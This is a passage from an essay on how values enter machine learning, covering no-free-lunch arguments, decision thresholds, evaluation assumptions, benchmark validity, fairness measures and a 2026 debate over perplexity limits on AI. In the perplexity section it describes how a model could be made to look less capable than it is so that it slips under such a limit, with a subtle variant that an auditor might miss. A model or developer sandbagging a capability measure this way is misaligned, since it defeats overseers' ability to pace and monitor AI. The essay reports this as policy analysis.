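average over all f of (the share of unseen inputs that A's model gets wrong) = 1/2.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Developers often use *cross-validation*, in which they hide part of the training data, fit several models to the rest and keep the one that best predicts the hidden part. In Wolpert's view, keeping the model that predicts it worst would be equally justified.

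Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, uses the theorem to argue that choosing between scientific theories requires non-epistemic values. If scientists assume nothing about the problem, every way of choosing a theory has the same expected accuracy, so they can't use accuracy to choose between theories. Nor can they use simplicity, because the epistemic reason for preferring simple theories is that they are supposed to be more accurate. Dotan concludes that non-epistemic values are the natural way to make the choice. In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, an outline for a 2018 conference, Dotan explains the appeal of arguing from a theorem. Critics can dismiss historical examples as lapses by imperfect scientists, or as peculiar to politically charged subjects, but neither objection applies to a theorem about all learning algorithms.

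The weak point is the averaging because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, giving every f the same weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. It is the same as supposing that someone tossed a fair coin to label each kind of scan. Six tosses carry no information about the next two, so no algorithm can do better than 50%. Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, likewise deny that the theorem gives all hypotheses the same average expected error.

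Equal weights are not neutral either, because they depend on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all side lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is at most 1 cm is 1/2. But those same cubes have a volume of at most 1 cm³, and the maximum is 8 cm³, so if all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

Dotan's argument can survive this objection. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, notes that other versions of the theorem don't assume equal weights and state only that every learning algorithm does badly in some possible situations. These versions are enough to show that algorithms need assumptions, but they add little to the simpler point about underdetermination and leave open what kind of assumption can resolve it.

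Values can break the tie in the table, though only in a limited way. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 9. Each unseen kind is healthy in half of the completions, so flagging both kinds gives an average loss of 0.5 per kind, whereas flagging neither gives 4.5. The hospital therefore has a reason to flag both, but no more reason than before to believe that either is sick. Non-epistemic values can determine what to do when the evidence is insufficient, but it is much less clear that they can settle what is true.

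### Epistemic reasons for choosing an algorithm

Sterkenburg agrees that values enter the design of learning algorithms but thinks that arguments like Johnson's and Dotan's reach this conclusion too quickly, partly because "value-laden" can mean several things. In a causal sense, every algorithm used in the world is trivially value-laden, since somebody had to decide that the problem was worth working on. Sterkenburg therefore follows the philosopher Zina Ward in asking what reasons people have for their choices. A *motivating reason* moves a person to make a choice, while a *justifying reason* counts in favour of it. Ward's example is a politician who owns a nursing-home company and votes for better healthcare for the elderly. The politician's motivating reason is profit, but the need to reduce inequalities in healthcare could still justify the vote.

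An assumption that goes beyond the data can have purely epistemic motives. Sterkenburg adapts an example from the philosopher John Norton, in which a chemist examines one sample of a salt and notes the form of its crystals. If the chemist already believes that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form, one sample is enough to support a conclusion about all other samples of that salt. The chemist holds this belief because it seems true. It is a factual assumption about crystals, so the argument about competing lists of values does not obviously apply to it.

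Johnson could ask what justifies the belief about crystals, then what justifies that answer, and so on. David Hume argued that this questioning never reaches a final justification, because any argument that unseen cases will resemble seen ones already assumes that they will. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume was right, non-epistemic values can't provide that justification either, or they would have solved Hume's problem. Johnson concedes in a footnote that the decisive step would be to show that only non-epistemic values can end the questioning, and suggests that the decision to stop asking for reasons is a practical one. This assumes that designers have to make such a decision, which Sterkenburg points out is open to dispute.

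Learning theory also provides epistemic justifications for some general methods. The simplest is *empirical risk minimisation*, which means fixing a class of models in advance and choosing the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose the class contains N models and the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's error rate on future cases exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most

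2√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 models, 10,000 scans and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.6 percentage points. No such guarantee exists for choosing the model with the most mistakes. But the guarantee does not show whether the class contains a good model, so developers must use what they know about the subject to choose a promising class. They could make the class larger, but with a million models the bound rises to 5.9 points.

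Sterkenburg thinks this division undermines Johnson's claim that the choice of assumptions always depends on a social context. Theorists developed the general method and its guarantee while looking for a foundation for accurate prediction, and an engineer in any context can appeal to their reasons. The choice of model class is more specific to the context, but it can also be motivated by accuracy.

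Sterkenburg's main example is a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 and trained on postcodes from mail passing through Buffalo, New York. They used a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image. They reasoned that a detector useful in one place is probably useful elsewhere, and that a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly. These claims about images are reasons to expect the program to be accurate.

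But such reasons did not determine the whole design. LeCun and colleagues minimised a squared error because a count of misread digits changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for gradient descent, a method that reduces error in small steps. They also had to choose starting values for the weights without evidence that any one choice was best. Theorists make similar compromises when they assume that examples are drawn independently, partly because this simplifies the mathematics. Sterkenburg concludes that some non-epistemic judgment is unavoidable whenever people turn a theory into a working algorithm.

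This is a weaker conclusion than Johnson's. Choosing a squared error because it is easy to compute is a practical judgment, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether to count it with social and ethical values. The starting weights of a digit reader, for example, hardly seem to express a view about justice. But Sterkenburg doubts that the design of the learning algorithm can be separated from earlier decisions about what to predict and how to measure error, where ethical considerations enter more easily. The epistemic side of the case is also weaker for today's largest neural networks, which have so many weights that the classical guarantees provide little information about them. Sterkenburg notes that theorists do not yet understand why these networks work so well on new data.

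### Inductive risk and the decision threshold

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner set out the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a conclusion. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, a manufacturer should be surer that its buckles are sound if they are for seat belts than if they are for trousers. The argument does not require showing that simplicity or accuracy is itself a social value.

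Heather Douglas, another philosopher of science, later added that scientists have authority in public life, so they have a duty to consider what will happen if they are wrong and people act on their claims. Johnson applies both points to software that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75% might be tolerable if the software switches on office lights, but it needs to be nearly perfect if a self-driving car uses it to avoid pedestrians.

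For a yes-or-no decision, the argument can be put in a formula. Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative), and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_FP, because it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Not flagging has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Flagging is better when

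(1 − p)·c_FP < p·c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > t, where t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the hospital should flag anyone whose probability of disease is above 10%. For a patient at 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 from flagging and 1.8 from not flagging, even though the patient is probably healthy. Many classifiers use a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. A developer who leaves the setting at 0.5 has therefore judged them to be equally bad, perhaps without noticing. The threshold should be above 0.5 when a false alarm is the worse mistake. If wrongly detaining someone is nine times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, t is 0.9.

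Philosophers have tried to limit what the argument proves. *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal* (2023) argues that Douglas has shown only a conflict between the value-free ideal and other ideals. On this view, a scientist may have good moral reasons to depart from the ideal, but it remains an ideal for anyone concerned with truth alone. This may preserve the ideal as a standard for belief, but it gives little help to an engineer whose program must either flag a patient or not.

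Sikorski and Liu offer an apparent counterexample from automated science. They argue that only epistemic values are involved when Robot Scientist, a system described in 2004, proposes hypotheses, designs and conducts experiments, and interprets the results. Rudner would presumably have asked how the designers decided when the system had enough evidence to reject a hypothesis. The answer may hardly matter if a mistake only wastes an experiment, but it would matter more if a hospital acted on the result.

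### Leaving the threshold to the user

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey discussed a natural reply to Rudner, that scientists could stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses and report only how probable each one is. An algorithm could likewise report that a patient has a 20% chance of disease and let the hospital set t. Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey thought this position had "great difficulties" of its own, a detail that later discussions often miss.

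Rudner anticipated the reply, arguing that to report a probability of 20% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which could also be wrong. Defenders of the value-free ideal answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson allows that this answer might suit computers better than people, because a computer may come closer to calculating probabilities as an ideal reasoner would, but adds that it would exempt few algorithms in practice, since most then classify cases or trigger actions.

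Users may also treat a probability as a decision. COMPAS, a program that American courts use, scores how likely defendants are to offend again. Its developer's guide describes the score as the first of five steps and leaves the later ones to the people handling the case. Johnson cites research showing that such scores still influence judges' rulings. That influence is a good reason to study how people use a score, but it does not show that calculating the score required a moral judgment.

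The strongest reason to doubt that predicting probabilities removes values from the algorithm is that the estimates contain errors, and it matters where those errors fall. Suppose there are four equally large groups of patients, whose true chances of disease are 5%, 15%, 45% and 55%. Model C gets the first two groups right but gives everyone in the last two 50%. Model D gets the last two right but gives everyone in the first two 10%. Both models have the same average squared error. A hospital that flags patients using a threshold of 10% should prefer C, because D gives the same estimate to both low-risk groups. A user with a threshold of 50% should prefer D.

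Squared error rates the two models equally because it gives every threshold the same importance. To see this, set c_FP + c_FN = 1, so that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. A sick patient with an estimated probability of p goes unflagged at every threshold above p. Adding up the cost over those thresholds gives

∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2,

which is half the squared error for that patient. The same calculation for a healthy patient gives p²/2. Training on squared error therefore prepares a model for users with every possible threshold, although a particular hospital has only one. This would not matter with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, because the true probabilities are best at every threshold. With limited data, the choice of objective function can affect whose decisions the model serves well.

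Reporting probabilities is still an improvement for the hospital, which can set t at 0.1 without asking the developers to retrain the model. It can also change t later if doctors find that false alarms do more harm than they expected. Two further questions are how to tell legitimate influences of values from illegitimate ones, and what people assume when they use an accuracy score that counts all errors equally.

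### The rise of deep learning

Developers usually choose a learning algorithm that their field already regards as good, so the field's standards matter as much as any engineer's reasons. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) examine how those standards changed with the rise of *deep learning*, which uses neural networks with many layers.

Researchers competed every year from 2010 to 2017 to classify images from ImageNet, a database of over 14 million images. The success of a deep learning model in 2012 persuaded many of them to switch to it. Dotan and Milli argue that the contest, usually seen as fair, also changed what researchers counted as success, because it tested models with plenty of data and computing power, the conditions that suit deep learning best.

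Which of two learning algorithms performs better can depend on the test conditions, such as the amount of training data. Suppose one method is 80% accurate with a thousand training examples and 85% accurate with a million, while another is 70% accurate with a thousand and 95% accurate with a million. Both results are correct, but a field that runs most of its tests with a million examples will conclude that the second method is better, even though the first is better for someone who has only a thousand.

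According to Dotan and Milli, such a conclusion reinforces itself, because researchers who favour a type of model work on problems that suit it and build the tools it needs. Google and Facebook developed free software that made neural networks easier to build, and manufacturers designed chips for training them. Dotan and Milli reproduce figures from OpenAI showing that the computing power used for landmark results doubled about every two years before 2012 (about 40% growth a year) and every 3.4 months afterwards (more than elevenfold growth a year).

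Dotan and Milli argue that these standards have social consequences. Like Birhane and colleagues, they think the emphasis on large datasets and powerful computers centralises power. They add that it encourages the collection of personal data and requires a lot of energy. Researchers who gave more weight to privacy or the environment might have ranked the same methods differently.

Deep learning's success is nonetheless real. In 2020 Dotan and Milli listed logical reasoning among the things it did less well, but the AI systems that now write long formal proofs are deep neural networks. No choice of standards could have produced those proofs if the method did not work. But we can't tell from this history how well other methods would have done with the same money and effort, or whether people would have preferred the result.

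The old comparison between small and large datasets still matters to a hospital with only a few hundred scans of a rare disease. Its developers can often get around the shortage of scans by adapting a network that a larger organisation has already trained, but the hospital then depends on whoever could afford to train the network.

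## What an accuracy score assumes about a good model

Developers choosing between models they have trained usually start by comparing accuracy on test data. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) identify six assumptions people make when they treat the most accurate model as the best one to use. They point out that asking whether a model is good is like asking whether a glass is good. A parent buying a glass for a toddler wants one that won't break, while someone pouring wine for their boss wants one that looks impressive.

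### An accurate model that finds nobody

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill. Model A classifies every patient as healthy. Model B identifies most of the ill patients but also classifies some healthy patients as ill.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 0 | 45 |
| Ill patients missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92.5% |

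Model A is more accurate, although it is useless for finding illness. If a miss again counts as w false alarms, A's weighted total is 50w and B's is 5w + 70. B's total is lower when w is above 70/45, or about 1.56. For a serious disease, most doctors would set w much higher than that.

A test of statistical significance would not reveal the problem. For 115 patients, only one of the models gives the correct classification. A is correct for 70 of them and B for 45. If each model were equally likely to be the correct one, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so many researchers would call A's lead significant. The lead is probably real, but the hospital has little reason to care about it.

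Other scores rank B first, but they too imply how many false alarms count as much as one miss. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of ill patients and the share of healthy patients that a model classifies correctly. B gets 91% and A gets 50%. Since there are 19 healthy patients for every ill one, one miss lowers this score as much as 19 false alarms do.

The exchange rate in F1 changes with the model. If TP is the number of ill patients found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then

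F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Model B has an F1 score of 0.55, and model A has a score of 0. With a fixed number of ill patients, one more miss lowers F1 about as much as 2/F1 − 1 more false alarms. That is 2.7 false alarms for model B, but only 1.2 for a model with an F1 of 0.9. It would be odd to think that missing an ill patient matters less because the model is better overall. Hutchinson and colleagues also find F1 hard to interpret as a measure of usefulness, because it averages two rates that measure different things.

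### Six steps from understanding a model to counting its correct answers

Someone who wants to use a model needs to understand how it will interact with its *ecosystem*, meaning the people and technical systems around it. Hutchinson and colleagues write this goal as Understand(Model + Ecosystem). Each of their six assumptions replaces the goal with something simpler. Their formulas are shorthand, in which X stands for the model's inputs, Y for the true answers, Ŷ for the model's predictions and P for probability. Lowercase letters stand for single cases, and ≈ means that people treat two things as interchangeable.

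| Assumption | Simplification | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Understand(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Model + Ecosystem) | Normative |
| Abstraction from context | Utility(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) | Both |
| Ignoring inputs after prediction | Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, Y) | Both |
| Quantifiability | Utility(Ŷ, Y) ≈ the average of Utility(ŷ, y) over all cases | Normative |
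| Equivalent failures | The average of Utility(ŷ, y) ≈ P(ŷ = y) | Both |
| Test data validity | P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′), where ŷ′ and y′ come from the test data | Factual |

*Consequentialism* is the view that whether an action is right depends only on its consequences. Evaluators who adopt it leave out how developers made the model, including whether patients consented to the use of their scans and whether the people who labelled the scans were paid fairly. They also leave out duties that apply whatever the results, such as respect for human rights. A consequentialist could count these things by their consequences, since patients who discover that a hospital used their scans without permission may stop trusting it, but evaluations usually count only a model's direct effects. Anyone who believes that patients have a right to refuse will also object to unauthorised use that is never discovered.

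Evaluators next *abstract from context* by reducing the ecosystem to inputs and true answers, and the model to its predictions. This leaves out explanations, energy use and how people respond to the program. Suppose doctors working alone find 40 of the 50 ill patients. If they still read every scan and also follow up the ones B flags, they and B together should find 49, assuming their mistakes are independent of B's. If they read only the scans B flags, and still miss a fifth of the ill patients among them, they find 36. B's accuracy is 92.5% in both cases. How doctors respond is a factual question, but evaluators make a normative choice when they decide which effects matter.

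The variable Y also assumes there is one true answer and that people can know it. This is reasonable when the question is whether a bone is broken, but people from different cultures may interpret the same joke or photograph differently. Sometimes nobody can observe Y. When a bank refuses a loan because a model predicts a default, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Hutchinson and colleagues call the third assumption *input myopia*. Evaluators compare predictions with true answers and ignore everything else they know about each case. If a self-driving car's vision system fails to recognise a pedestrian, the error counts the same whether the pedestrian was on the pavement or crossing the road, unless someone looks at the images again. Model B might have found all of the 40 ill adults but only 5 of the 10 ill children. The hospital can check this if it recorded the patients'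 ages, but it still has to decide how much the difference matters.

*Quantifiability* is the assumption that a single number can represent everything a prediction does to a person, and that evaluators can average these numbers across people. Hutchinson and colleagues quote a paper on fairness in which "c is the cost of detention in units of crime prevented". Using these units makes the calculation possible, but someone has to decide how much crime prevention would justify locking a person up.

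Averaging also assumes that it doesn't matter how harm is distributed. The average is the same whether ten people each lose one unit or one person loses ten. *Maximin*, which ranks options by the result for the worst-off person, would favour spreading the loss. The hospital has to choose a model, so it can't avoid comparing harms, but choosing B over A commits it only to a w of at least 1.56. It doesn't have to decide whether w is 5 or 50, or whether the same w is right for every patient.

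The assumption of *equivalent failures* gives every correct prediction a utility of 1 and every mistake a utility of 0, so the average utility is the probability of a correct answer. This assumption puts A ahead of B. It also gives the same weight to mistaking one breed of dog for another as to labelling a person as an animal. When a model predicts a quantity, common scores use only the size of the error. They rate a recommended dose that is 10 milligrams too high the same as one that is 10 milligrams too low, even if only the higher dose is dangerous. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting each kind of error separately or by weighting it by how much harm it does, as the formula for a decision threshold does.

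*Test data validity* means that accuracy on the test data is a good estimate of accuracy in use. It can fail even if the model and the disease stay the same. B detects 90% of ill patients and correctly classifies 92.6% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients are ill, B would be 92.1% accurate and A 80%. B is more accurate than A whenever more than about 7.6% of patients are ill. A ranking from one hospital may therefore be wrong for another, even for people who accept all the other assumptions.

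The recorded answers may also be wrong. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test for language models, contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024 and its GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. This 1.5-percentage-point difference is smaller than the share of faulty questions, so it could partly reflect how the two models answered them.

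Few people believe that accuracy is all that matters, but Hutchinson and colleagues argue that more careful evaluations usually drop one or two of the assumptions and keep the others. For example, a robustness test may use data unlike the training data but still count all errors equally. Some fairness studies report different kinds of error for different groups but still use a single number to represent the effect on each person.

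### What researchers reported between 2017 and 2021

To see how researchers evaluate models, Hutchinson and colleagues sampled 200 papers from three leading conferences: ACL (language processing, 2017 to 2021), CVPR (computer vision, 2019 to 2021) and MICCAI (medical imaging, 2021). All but five of the papers evaluated a model.

| Number of papers that | ACL (97) | CVPR (73) | MICCAI (25) | All (195) |
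|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used test data distributed like the training data | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Used test data distributed differently | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| Reported statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Reported error bars or similar | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

The first two rows overlap because at least 33 papers used both kinds of test data. Up to 142 papers (73%) tested models only on data like their training data. Such a test can show that a model has done more than memorize its training examples, but it provides little evidence of how well the model would work at a hospital with different patients or scanners.

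Many authors wrote that their results were "significantly better", yet only 16% of the papers reported a calculation of significance, and only 13% reported error bars. Accuracy was the most common type of score, used in 76 papers. F1-type scores and closely related measures of how well a predicted image region overlaps the correct one made up another 74 counts. For a given number of correct detections, these scores penalize false alarms and misses equally. Few papers broke their results down by group, and none included a fairness analysis.

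These figures describe two research fields several years ago, so they can't show whether authors now report uncertainty more often, and a paper on chatbots today may use quite different tests. But rankings by benchmark score remain central. Freiesleben and Zezulka write in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025, revised August 2026) that researchers justify new algorithms largely by beating the best previous score. Benchmarks have also spread to other subjects, including meteorology, law and sociology. Individual datasets can lose their importance quickly. AI companies, for example, have stopped reporting MMLU scores because, according to Understanding AI, the scores are no longer rising.

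### Comparing methods instead of choosing a model to use

Researchers can reply that they use benchmarks to find out which learning method works better, not to tell a hospital what to buy. Hutchinson and colleagues accept this aim as legitimate. They call such evaluations *learner-centric*, because the conclusions are about the learning algorithm. *Application-centric* evaluations try to predict what will happen when people use a model in a particular place.

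The distinction explains some choices that would otherwise seem careless. Researchers testing whether a new type of network learns more from the same examples have good reason to draw the training and test data from one hospital, because differences between hospitals would make it harder to tell what caused a drop in accuracy. They can also use a score that covers many possible thresholds. *AUROC*, for example, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It measures how well the model separates the two groups, but a hospital that has already chosen a threshold needs to know the errors at that threshold.

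The reply holds when authors limit their conclusions to the learning methods they compared, under the conditions they tested. It fails when they infer that the winner is ready for use, or when a developer chooses a product by its place on a leaderboard. It also fails if the benchmark rewards something nobody would call good learning. The simplest learning algorithm, which ignores the inputs and always returns the most common answer in the training data, could have produced Model A, which is more accurate than B on these 1,000 patients. Researchers can prevent this by using equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, but they must first decide that finding the ill is part of the task.

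Researchers may compare methods for different purposes. In 1995 the computer scientist John Hooker distinguished scientific testing from competitive testing, which he argued is development rather than true research. Hutchinson and colleagues disagree, because engineering research has its own aims. A benchmark can help researchers find a faster or more accurate method even if nobody learns why the method works. But researchers with that aim should state in their paper what the method is for, because "better" in engineering depends on the intended use.

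### When a score supports a conclusion

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with intelligence tests. A test score records how someone answered a set of questions, but employers may use it to draw conclusions about general ability or to decide whom to hire. *Validity theory* is the study of what justifies such conclusions. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to benchmarks, with models in place of the people taking the test. They write the central idea as

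M(F) ∧ A → I.

Here F is the set of models, M(F) is their measured scores, A is a set of additional assumptions and I is the conclusion. The symbols ∧ and → mean "and" and "implies". The formula means that the scores support the conclusion only when combined with the assumptions.

The simplest conclusion is about how the same model would do on new cases from the same source. A benchmark measures a model's average error on n test cases,

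R̂ = (1/n) × (the sum of the errors on all n cases),

and researchers use R̂ to estimate R, the average error the model would make on an unlimited supply of such cases. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, three conditions are enough to justify this step:

- The test data are independent of the model, so developers did not, for example, train on them.
- The test cases are independent draws from a single distribution.
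- There are enough cases for R̂ to be close to R.

Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, and the number of cases needed depends on the conclusion. With 1,000 patients, a standard 95% confidence interval for B's accuracy runs from about 91% to 94%. The interval for the share of ill patients that B finds, which matters more to the hospital, is wider, from about 79% to 96%, because only 50 of the patients are ill.

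More ambitious conclusions need further assumptions. Researchers have treated rising scores on ImageNet, the image database behind the rise of deep learning, as evidence of progress in classifying images generally. That conclusion assumes that the results carry over to other image problems, and that these problems represent what people mean by image classification. Conclusions from low scores also depend on assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, sociologists found that every model predicted young people's life outcomes poorly. Some concluded that life outcomes are unpredictable, but the models might have done badly because they had too few examples or lacked important information.

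There are two main views of what validity is. On one, a test is valid if the thing it is supposed to measure actually affects the score. On the other, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, so the same benchmark can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the views are compatible, but use the second to set out a procedure:

1. State exactly what conclusion the score should support.
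2. List the conditions that would make the conclusion follow.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and repeat the process.

Suppose we want to conclude, in healthcare, that using model B will get more ill patients treated in time. This depends on conditions about both the task and outcomes. For the task, the labels must be correct, the test patients must resemble future ones, and classifying stored scans must be close enough to the work B would do in the clinic. For outcomes, doctors must respond to B's flags, and earlier treatment must help.

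A benchmark can provide evidence about the task, but little about what happens afterwards. B flags 115 patients, 70 of whom are healthy. If the hospital has the staff to examine only 60 of the 115 and picks them at random, it will reach about 23 of the 50 patients who are ill. More than half of the ill patients then go without an examination, even though the benchmark result is correct. To find out whether B improves treatment, the hospital would have to study what happens when doctors use it.

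This approach makes hidden premises easier to find, but it handles normative premises less well than factual ones. The third step is to look for evidence, which can't settle the value of w. The fourth step is more helpful. The developers could replace the conclusion that B is better with the conclusion that B's mistakes do less harm overall if a miss is worse than 1.56 false alarms. People with very different values could agree on that.

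### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

A debate among AI companies in late 2026 shows what happens when people want to use a score to make policy. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. They process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers measure the model's average surprise at N tokens of new text by its *loss*,

L = −(1/N) × (the sum of ln pᵢ over all N tokens),

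where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. Pachocki also suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to pass until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people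 AI can get*).

There is a good case for perplexity as a measure of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that its improvements have accompanied advances in reasoning and mathematics. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's and says he is eager to work on shared measures. But he writes that using loss as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would need to mitigate. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan argues such a limit would miss reinforcement learning, which he says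 is now the main source of gains in capability.

*Reinforcement learning* is a later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for doing well at tasks such as writing code, so pretraining loss does not include its effects. Lorica cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Pretraining then improved quickly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Loss therefore tracked OpenAI's progress badly in the first period and well in the second.

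In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would carry over reliably, particularly because companies under a cap would put more effort into other kinds of improvement.

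This is also Kaplan's worry about incentives. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods. Even if perplexity predicted capability well in the past, the limit itself could make it a worse predictor.

Developers can break the connection more directly by gaming the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, its loss on ordinary text is infinite, and it would satisfy any limit on how low perplexity may go. An auditor would notice this obvious trick but might miss a subtler one. Under such a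 limit, developers would gain by making a model look worse than it is, whereas the usual worry about benchmarks is that developers will make a model look better.

Comparing companies' models is also difficult. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰, so they predict it equally well. If one divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 20, the first has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16, and the second has a perplexity of 2², or 4. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but companies also test their models on different text. According to Faisal, Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights, for such reasons. Larsen, Lifland and Westover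 think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

A shared dataset would make the numbers comparable, but they still wouldn't measure danger. Loss is an average over tokens, so a small improvement at predicting punctuation can count as much as an improvement at planning a cyberattack. Loss also doesn't reflect who can use the model or how well its developer monitors it. Someone who argues that a model is safe because its perplexity is above the limit must assume that none of this matters much. Pachocki's proposal is more cautious because it allows for other measurements, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki himself lists four difficulties: comparing companies, the lack of a clear link to evaluations that people can act on, progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low perplexity can go.

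Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. They think it would delay progress somewhat, even if companies later made up some of the lost time, and that an imperfect standard could improve. They are not very worried that the limit isn't linked to evaluations, because they believe developers should slow down now and perplexity only has to work well enough to slow them. Someone who thinks development should continue until a model becomes dangerous needs a measure that shows when that happens, and would have much less reason to accept the same limit.

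## What fairness measures assume about the world

A model can be accurate on average and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures that would reveal this, usually by comparing groups that discrimination law protects, such as women and men or people of different races. The measures can give conflicting results for the same model, and choosing between them requires an assumption about how well the recorded data describe each group, which can't be checked from those data alone.

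### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Five quantities describe how the model treats a group of applicants:

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of the group who would repay.
- The *approval rate* is the share of the group whom the model approves.
- The *false negative rate*, FNR, is the share of would-be repayers whom the model refuses.
- The *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves.
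- The *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of approved applicants who repay.

A model has *equal approval rates* if it approves the same share of every group. It has *equality of opportunity* if the false negative rate is the same for every group, so that people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan whatever their group. It has *equal predictive value* if the positive predictive value is the same for every group, so that approved applicants are equally likely to repay whatever their group.

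Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equality of opportunity as an alternative to equal approval rates. A bank could equalise approval rates by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, which would be unfair to good applicants in the second. And if one group repays more often, equal approval rates rule out even a model that is always right. Equality of opportunity always permits such a model, as does *equalised odds*, a stricter measure that requires equal false negative and false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues write that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it matches the actual outcome. But a bank can only compare its predictions with recorded outcomes, so this defence holds in practice only if the records are right.

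### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute about these measures concerns COMPAS, the program that scores how likely defendants are to offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores had equal predictive value, since high-risk defendants of both races reoffended about equally often. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct, because the quantities obey the equation

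FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

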